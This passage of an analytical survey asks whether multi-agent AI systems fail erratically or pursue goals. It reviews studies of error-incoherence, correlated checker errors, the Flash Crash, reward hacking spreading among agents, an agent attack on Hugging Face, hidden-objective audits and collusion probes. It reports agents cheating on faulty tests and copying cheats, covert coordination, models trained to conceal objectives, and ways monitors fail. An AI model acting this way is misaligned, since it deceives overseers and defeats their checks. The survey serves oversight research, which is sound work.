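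Similarly, if system B did each of its hundred tasks three times and took the majority answer, it would fail a task only when at least two attempts failed. The chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, so B's failures would drop from five a day to fewer than one. A would still fail five tasks a day, because all three attempts at those tasks would fail. An operator can therefore prevent most of B's failures without predicting which tasks will fail, even though B's individual failures are harder to predict.

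This works only if someone can compare the attempts before they take effect. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent in the real world often cannot return to where it started. The hospital's buyer could draft three orders and send only the middle one, but it could not take back payments it had already sent.

### Problems with the ratio

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, not how much error there is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost never wrong but scores as almost completely incoherent. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. Hägele and colleagues reply that they wanted to study what errors look like separately from how often they happen. That is reasonable to study, but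 it means a high score cannot show that a system's behaviour is unpredictable overall.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem when they re-measured the study's own data. For multiple-choice answers given as single letters, the score on one question is approximately

(1 − share of the commonest answer) ÷ (1 − share of the right answer)

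If the most common answer is the right one, the two shares are equal and the score is about 1, however rarely the model errs. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125. A model that picks evenly among three options scores 0.940, which is lower than the score of the model that is usually right.

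The score for a whole test has the same flaw. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them, and it answers the other five correctly except for 20% of the time. It makes 60 errors, and 10 of them differ from its most common answer to the question, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model always gets the first five right and is wrong 10% of the time on the rest. It makes 5 errors, which all differ from its most common answer, so its error-incoherence is 1. The larger model changes its answer half as often and makes a twelfth as many errors, yet its error-incoherence is six times as high.

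Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the same data, including how often two answers to a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA. These measures are more useful than the ratio for predicting a model's next answer, and by these measures the larger models were easier to predict.

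The finding about long reasoning holds up better against this criticism. On harder questions, a model's most common answer is more often wrong, which by itself should lower the ratio, but Hägele and colleagues found that the ratio rose.

The cause of the rise is less clear. Comparing answers within each question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but a long argument may be able to reach several plausible answers where a short one can reach only the obvious one. The variety would then come as much from the question as from the model. A model that was already likely to give either of two answers might also reason for longer as a result. In that case, length could be a warning sign even if cutting the reasoning short didn't help.

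Varied behaviour can also be harmless. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question has two reasonable readings, or because the model has no preference. They cite a study that asked models to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Random behaviour can even be the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who settles on one move is easy to beat.

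The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that errors grow less consistent on long tasks, but argues that the paper's single score combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies, so an engineer who knows only that variance is high does not yet know what to fix.

### Deception and badly chosen goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also criticizes the study for largely assuming away deceptive systems, which would behave well until they had a chance to do something else. One of the study's authors has replied that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted.

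That is true of its behaviour as a whole, but a tester can measure only the behaviour that shows up in tests. A deceptive system is a deliberate form of System C. If it gave the approved answer in all 30 samples, the tester would record no error of either kind. If it made a few honest mistakes, those would probably look erratic, and the tester might conclude it had no hidden aim. The experiments therefore don't show how common such systems will be.

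Hägele and colleagues raise a different limitation themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training goal + departure of the training goal from what people intended

Improving a model's skill can reduce only the first part. The researchers believe their tasks had no serious mismatch of the second kind, because a multiple-choice question has a right answer and a program either passes its unit tests or fails. Where people have specified the goal badly, the researchers expect the second part to dominate as models improve, because variance and the first part both shrink towards zero.

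The hospital's unified agent shows how this could happen. Because of how it is scored, it orders five cartons too few each week. A more capable agent would find the cheapest order more reliably, and so would leave out those five cartons more consistently. The study is therefore weak evidence that capable AI will fail erratically in jobs where nobody can write down exactly what they want.

### What the authors changed

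One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors, replying to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The earlier abstract by Hägele and colleagues refers to a model's "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" for the measure.

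They also revised the accompanying blog post. It originally presented the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, and it now calls them "a piece of evidence". It now describes the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also replaced a warning that incoherent AI isn't safe AI with a section on the method's limits. The warning was sound, though, because the experiments don't measure how much harm an erratic error does.

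The revised abstract still says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". That is accurate for the ratio, but the re-measurement by Graham and colleagues makes it poor evidence that more intelligent models behave less consistently.

### Newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 chat models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, on 175 short questions. They chose questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily excuse a contradiction, such as whether someone who has had four beers should drive home. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The chat models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and each gave answers with a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

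Models deliberately trained on one narrow bad habit were much less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 twenty times who it was, it gave the same account each time. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts. Safety researchers often use such models as stand-ins for an AI with settled bad goals, but a model whose account of itself changes between runs is a doubtful stand-in.

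The test shows that newer models can be very steady on short, clear questions. It is weak evidence about rare answers, since a model that gives a dangerous reply 1% of the time has an 82% chance of never giving it in 20 tries. It also included no long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found errors to be most erratic.

Rabanser and colleagues did test agents on longer jobs. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. To measure whether an agent repeats its successes and failures, they used

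consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. System A would score 1 and System B 0.81. Consistency remained low across the models, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever the models allowed it. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order.

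Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. The measure may also contribute, because a weak model that fails a task every time scores as perfectly consistent. Neither this result nor the one from Graham and colleagues settles how intelligence affects predictability in general, since one study used long tasks and the other used short questions.

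An unsteady agent would be easier to work with if it could predict its own failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent that discriminates well reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. System B could report 95% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated without indicating which five would fail. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

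On very long jobs, agents can also fail in a way that System B doesn't illustrate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. These meltdowns show no clear link to the agent's memory filling up. A meltdown is more like B failing at everything in one day than like its usual five scattered mistakes, so average profit is a poor predictor of how the next run will go.

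### From single models to composites

Hägele and colleagues measured single models. Even on SWE-bench, one model took all the actions. Applying their results to composites is therefore an inference, stronger for some results than for others.

A composite may take many steps before it produces anything, so the finding about long tasks gives some reason to expect erratic failures. The ordering agents that Long and colleagues put in a supply chain also differed more from run to run as the weeks passed. But a composite doesn't have to vary between runs. The hospital's four components follow fixed rules, so a manager could forecast their shortages by running the rules on a computer first. This method would work even if the components conflicted, but not if their behavior varied from run to run.

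The ensembling result is harder to apply to composites because it comes from many attempts at one question, whereas the forecaster, buyer, planner and checker do different jobs and pass their results along. Even components that do the same job may share mistakes, and *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model are wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. To measure a composite's error-incoherence, a tester would have to run the whole system many times on each task, because testing the components separately would miss the errors that arise between them.

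## Does combining components cancel errors or spread them?

A composite can be unreliable even when each of its components is reliable. If a job takes ten steps and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

Engineers add checkers to raise that figure. If a checker inspects every step and catches 80% of the errors, and someone corrects each error it catches, the chance of a remaining error falls from 1% to 0.2% per step. The whole job then succeeds 98% of the time. A checker with the same blind spots as the workers might catch only 30% of the errors. That leaves 0.7% per step, and the job succeeds 93% of the time. The difference matters more in longer jobs:

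| Checker | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 90% | 37% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 93% | 50% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 98% | 82% |

Adding another checker helps only if it catches errors that the existing checker misses. If it independently catches 80% of those errors, the ten-step job's success rate rises from 98% to 99.6%. If it is an exact copy of the existing checker, the rate stays at 98%.

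Checkers can also introduce errors. A checker that catches 80% of bad steps but rejects 2% of good ones would raise about five false alarms for every two errors it caught, because good steps are much more common. The hospital's checker raised a false alarm when it stopped payment on a genuine invoice, which delayed the next delivery.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how far models agree beyond what their accuracy explains:

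similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. On questions with more options, the measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

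Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two multiple-choice tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty explains little of the trend. If the trend continues, models that check other models' work will become more likely to miss their mistakes, just as the remaining mistakes become too subtle for people to find.

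When models graded each other's answers, all nine judges also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

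### What this costs a panel or a checker

Averaging many answers from one model removes its variance but not its bias. A panel of different models could in principle also cancel some of the bias, if the models were biased in different directions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the number of judges, *k*, and the average correlation between their errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

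effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.13). Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391). The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those.

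Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But panels do no better where the answers are more definite. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

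No method of choosing among several models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.1%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but the result suggests that comparing models two at a time underestimates how often they all fail together.

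Chen also found that it is hard to benefit from variety among models. In a pool of 15 models, the best one was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one was right 96.7% of the time. Four programs that tried to pick the right model for each question closed almost none of that gap. When the models were equally good, a mixed group did beat a group whose errors were more similar.

For a single worker and a single checker, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim:

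both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the worker accepts 5% of false claims and the checker accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both, so the checker catches 90% of the worker's errors. With a correlation of 0.36, about 2.9% get past both, and the checker catches only 43% of the worker's errors. With a correlation of 0.26, it catches 56%.

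Those two correlations are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 open models on five sets of claims, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. Same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% while same-family pairs accepted 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. An operator choosing a model as a checker should therefore consider how accurate it is before considering who made it.

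Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test can't detect the error, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

All these studies gave the same questions to every model. A composite can do better by giving its checker different information or a different method. The hospital's checker compares two numbers on two documents, so it won't repeat a language model's misreading of a contract. A program that tests software by running it has the same advantage over a model that only reads the code. Goel and colleagues note that checking an answer can also be easier than producing it, a difference that multiple-choice tests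 do not measure.

### Feedback and tight coupling

The arithmetic so far assumes that errors travel in one direction, from worker to checker to user. In many composites they come back. Suppose an error of ten cartons in an order causes a further error half as large in the next round, which causes another half as large again. The errors add up to 20 cartons. In general, if each round returns a fraction *g* of the previous error, the total is the original error multiplied by

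1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

When g is 0.9, an error of ten cartons grows to 100. When g is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. The hospital's growing swings between shortage and glut come from such a loop. This can happen even if every component works correctly, because g depends on how they are connected.

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the best-known account of how such connections cause disasters. Perrow singled out two properties. A system is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled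 but fails in fairly simple ways. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning that they are built into the design even if they are rare.

Perrow argued that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others. He also thought it was hard to organise for both complexity and tight coupling. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires a fast, rehearsed response from the centre. Other researchers have replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Training and discipline may therefore matter more than Perrow thought.

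An AI composite can easily be both complex and tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms. Its components may exchange ordinary language, so almost any output can affect almost any later decision, and they may act much faster than a person can read. Nautilus' *Why the flash crash really matters* describes modern financial markets in the same terms. These markets are also a well-documented case of many programs with no common aim causing harm.

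### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The trouble began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the account that two US regulators published later that year. It describes several kinds of trader, each with its own purpose:

| Trader | Purpose | What it did |
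|---|---|---|
| A mutual fund company | Protect the shares it already owned against a fall | Ran a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, whatever the price |
| High-frequency traders | Make small profits on very fast trades without holding much | Bought some of those contracts, then resold them, often to one another |
| Arbitrageurs | Profit from price differences between markets | Bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market |
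| Long-term buyers | Acquire an investment | Bought heavily, but less than long-term sellers sold |
| Small investors | Limit their losses | Had standing "stop-loss" orders, which sold their shares automatically once prices fell far enough |

The fund's program began selling at 2:32 p.m. New York time, aiming to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that when high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Its rule counted repeated trades of the same contracts the same way as purchases by new buyers. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

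By 2:45, long-term sellers had sold about 80,000 E-mini contracts and long-term buyers had bought about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Those were 13 and 10 times the usual amounts for that time of day. Buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%, and it had lost some 600 of those points in five minutes. Some individual shares did far worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

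At 2:45:28, after the E-mini had dropped 12.75 points in half a second, an automatic safeguard paused trading in it for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling. It didn't require anyone to know who had caused the fall, and the fund's program kept selling until 2:51 as the price rose.

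How much the pause contributed to the recovery is uncertain, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without it. The pause also covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares continued to fall after 2:45, partly because stop-loss orders were still triggering sales in a market with few buyers.

People still disagreed about the cause years later. The regulators' report emphasised the fund's program, but Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two agencies, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large sell orders he intended to cancel. One of the regulators alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, re-examined the day's trading and, according to Fortune (2016), judged it "highly unlikely"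 that Sarao's orders were the cause.

It is just as hard to say whether the high-frequency traders made an error. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it, found that these traders responded to price changes during the crash in the same way as on the three days before. The same behaviour had been harmless on Monday. High-frequency traders and other short-term dealers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. A rule that is safe for one component under normal conditions may be dangerous when another component does something unusual.

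The crash partly supports both sides of the argument about scattered goals. Traders with different aims spread the damage from one market to another, which didn't require any of them to want a crash. But they weren't trying to keep prices down, and buyers had good reason to return once prices were low enough.

### Do scattered goals stay scattered?

The trading programs of 2010 followed the same rules throughout the crash, but language-model agents can read and imitate one another's work, so one agent's misbehaviour can spread to the whole group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

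Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In most experiments, the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

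When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents shown that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't shown the sentence.

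Seeing a teammate cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One cheat is therefore enough for the behaviour to take hold in a team. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, there would be a 69% chance that at least one would cheat. Testing agents individually would make cheating look fairly rare and give little warning of what the team might do.

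Agents still copied cheats that had been caught. When a note in the record reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In terms of the opening arithmetic, the reviewer caught more than 99% of the errors, but leaving the rejected work in the record produced new ones. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

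The habit could also carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem that started with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% versus 32%). Clearing an agent's memory between jobs may be a useful precaution.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spread depended heavily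 on the task.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already labelled as accepted in the record. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

Results might be better in everyday work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and no agent could pass the tests honestly. Every model Vaid tested except Claude Opus 5.5 cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A component that behaved this way could stop a cheat from being passed along if the other components couldn't bypass it.

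### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more cooperation than Vaid's experiments. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's records of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on their shared message board when the attack peaked.

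One agent acted as a coordinator, but it issued only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. Some attempts at coordination broke down into conflicts. The group was therefore not a unified agent, but its internal conflicts did not prevent a large joint attack. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the goal of attacking the site came from another AI agent, not from any human.

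The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never appeared there, so the figure does not show how many would have joined if they could. The investigators also had only six days on site and relied on AI agents to read most of the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

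### Are copies of one model a fair test?

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all taking the same kind of test, and many were trying to get a passing score on tasks that could not be completed as set. Vaid's agents also shared a model and a goal in most experiments. The hospital's forecaster, buyer, planner and checker have four different goals, so results from near-identical agents may not apply to them.

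Sharing a model and sharing a goal could have separate effects. Copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same information, so if one is inclined to use a cheat, the others are likely to be too. Using copies in the test is realistic because engineers often build a composite by giving one model several sets of instructions. Using different models may not solve the problem. Vaid found that several models would copy an accepted cheat, and also cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

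A shared goal is a less realistic condition, and it probably makes cheating spread further. In both studies, a trick that helped one agent would help the others too. Suppose the hospital's buyer found that it could get large orders past the checker by splitting each invoice into small ones. The conflict between the buyer's and planner's goals would protect the hospital here, because the extra stock would cost the planner points, giving it good reason to resist the trick and none to copy it.

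The protection would fail if all four components could alter the file that holds their scores. They disagree about how much saline to buy, but each would gain from a higher score, so a trick for editing the file could spread among them as easily as among identical agents. More generally, components with opposed tasks may still all benefit from getting around the system that measures them.

A fairer test would vary the models and their goals separately. Some teams would consist of copies of one model and others of different models, and teams of each type would have either a shared goal or conflicting goals. The researchers would then plant two kinds of cheat, one that helped a single component at the others' expense and one that raised every component's score. If only the second kind spread through the teams with conflicting goals, designers would know to rely on conflicting goals for ordinary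 decisions, but to give no component access to the scoring.

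## Can inspection reveal what a composite is aiming at?

An operator who relies on conflicting goals to keep components in check has to know what those goals are. A component's assigned task is only a first guess at its goal, because training can give a model aims that nobody specified. With a unified agent, an inspector looks for a stable objective, one that still explains the agent's behaviour when circumstances change. That objective should also be detectable in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

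### Recognising a known goal

Arghal and colleagues looked for both signs in a model whose goal they had set. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids with walls to a marked square, and compared each step with the best route. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, mirroring it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was heading for the goal rather than repeating habits tied to particular layouts.

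When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. With the door gone, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its steps off the best route were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An inspector who didn't know the goal might have concluded that getting keys was also one of the model's goals.

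Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and its goal within two steps of their true positions on average. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been pursuing its goal with a poor picture of where things were.

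It is harder to show that the activations a probe reads also drive behaviour. The researchers swapped in activations from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once. A probe that reads a single layer can therefore be accurate without showing where to change the goal.

### Searching for a hidden goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's objective without knowing what to look for. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic graders used in training, and not to reveal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

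In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right.

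The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write varied scraps of text, which the target model continued without the usual chat format. A model trained to guard its answers as an assistant may be less guarded when it is only completing text. Tools that read or altered activations did less well overall, and one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Even tools that found good evidence did not always help, because the auditor might use them too little or fail to distinguish the evidence from noise.

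Success also depended on how the model had been trained. When it had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, runs with the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. The tool's advantage largely disappeared when the model had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. A goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might resemble neither case, so these rates are a rough guide to real audits. They are also generous, because an operator given ten guesses would have to investigate at least nine wrong ones.

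Another approach is to change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour follows. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI used invented documents to teach a model that its grader favoured one thing and that some other authority, such as users or the law, favoured another. They did this at several stages of training to see whether the model increasingly sided with the grader. The method can distinguish the aim of doing the task from the aim of pleasing whoever scores it, although the two usually lead to the same behaviour. Its results in one model may not hold for others. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the shift towards the grader.

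### How far a goal depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse running towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. On their view, a score for goal-directedness measures how well the observer's model fits the animal or machine. Looking inside may not reveal the goal either. A mouse could learn to find cheese by searching for something yellow, and its brain might then contain no representation of cheese.

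They support this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given only a network's weights could not identify which task the network had learned. This evidence is weaker than their argument because networks can do the same job with very different weights, so the classifier may have been unable to find a pattern. Arghal and colleagues had an easier problem because they read the activations of one model whose task they knew.

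An observer can also rule out some descriptions by changing the situation. If the hungry mouse ignores the cheese when bread is nearby, it probably didn't want cheese in particular. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful, and object mainly to treating them as facts about the system. For oversight, a useful description may be enough if it still predicts what the system will do under new conditions.

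### Four correct goals and no explanation

Suppose an inspector audits the hospital's composite and correctly reads the goals of the forecaster, buyer, planner and checker, none of which are hidden. None of these goals includes a swing between shortage and glut, so the inspector would not find it by reading them. The swing comes from how the components are connected.

An inspector who watched only the deliveries might make a different mistake and conclude that the composite aims for ever larger ones, because it orders 480 cartons and is then on course for 600. That conclusion predicts the next order quite well. It would fail as soon as the supplier dropped the bulk discount, because the buyer would no longer have a reason to save up requests and the large orders would stop. A manager can stop large deliveries by removing their cause if they are only a by-product, but should expect an agent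 that aims for them to look for another way to get them.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating agents together and watching what they do, without assuming any goals. This works better than an audit for the hospital, because the components follow fixed rules and a simulation would show the first shortage in advance. But the simulation has to resemble real use, and they concede that the way people use AI agents keeps changing. The hospital would have to run it again whenever the supplier changed its prices or somebody replaced a component.

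### Probing several agents at once

Some researchers inspect the activations of several agents together, but they look for collusion, in which some of the agents secretly work towards an outcome the operator has not approved. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions, scored every agent and combined the scores into a verdict on the group. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen colluding group a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

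They then tested the probes on games of blackjack in which agents counted cards together and passed information through public signals. The best method for each of four open models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Language models that read only the transcripts could not distinguish the colluding games from the honest ones without examples of the signalling. The probes generalized only partly to collusion that nobody had asked for. In one set of such cases, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so the transcripts would have given a reader almost no evidence of it.

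High scores like these can come from detecting the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself, because in most such tests every colluding agent has received that instruction and no honest agent has. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused it. Committees of three to eight agents talked for four rounds and then voted on two options. A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

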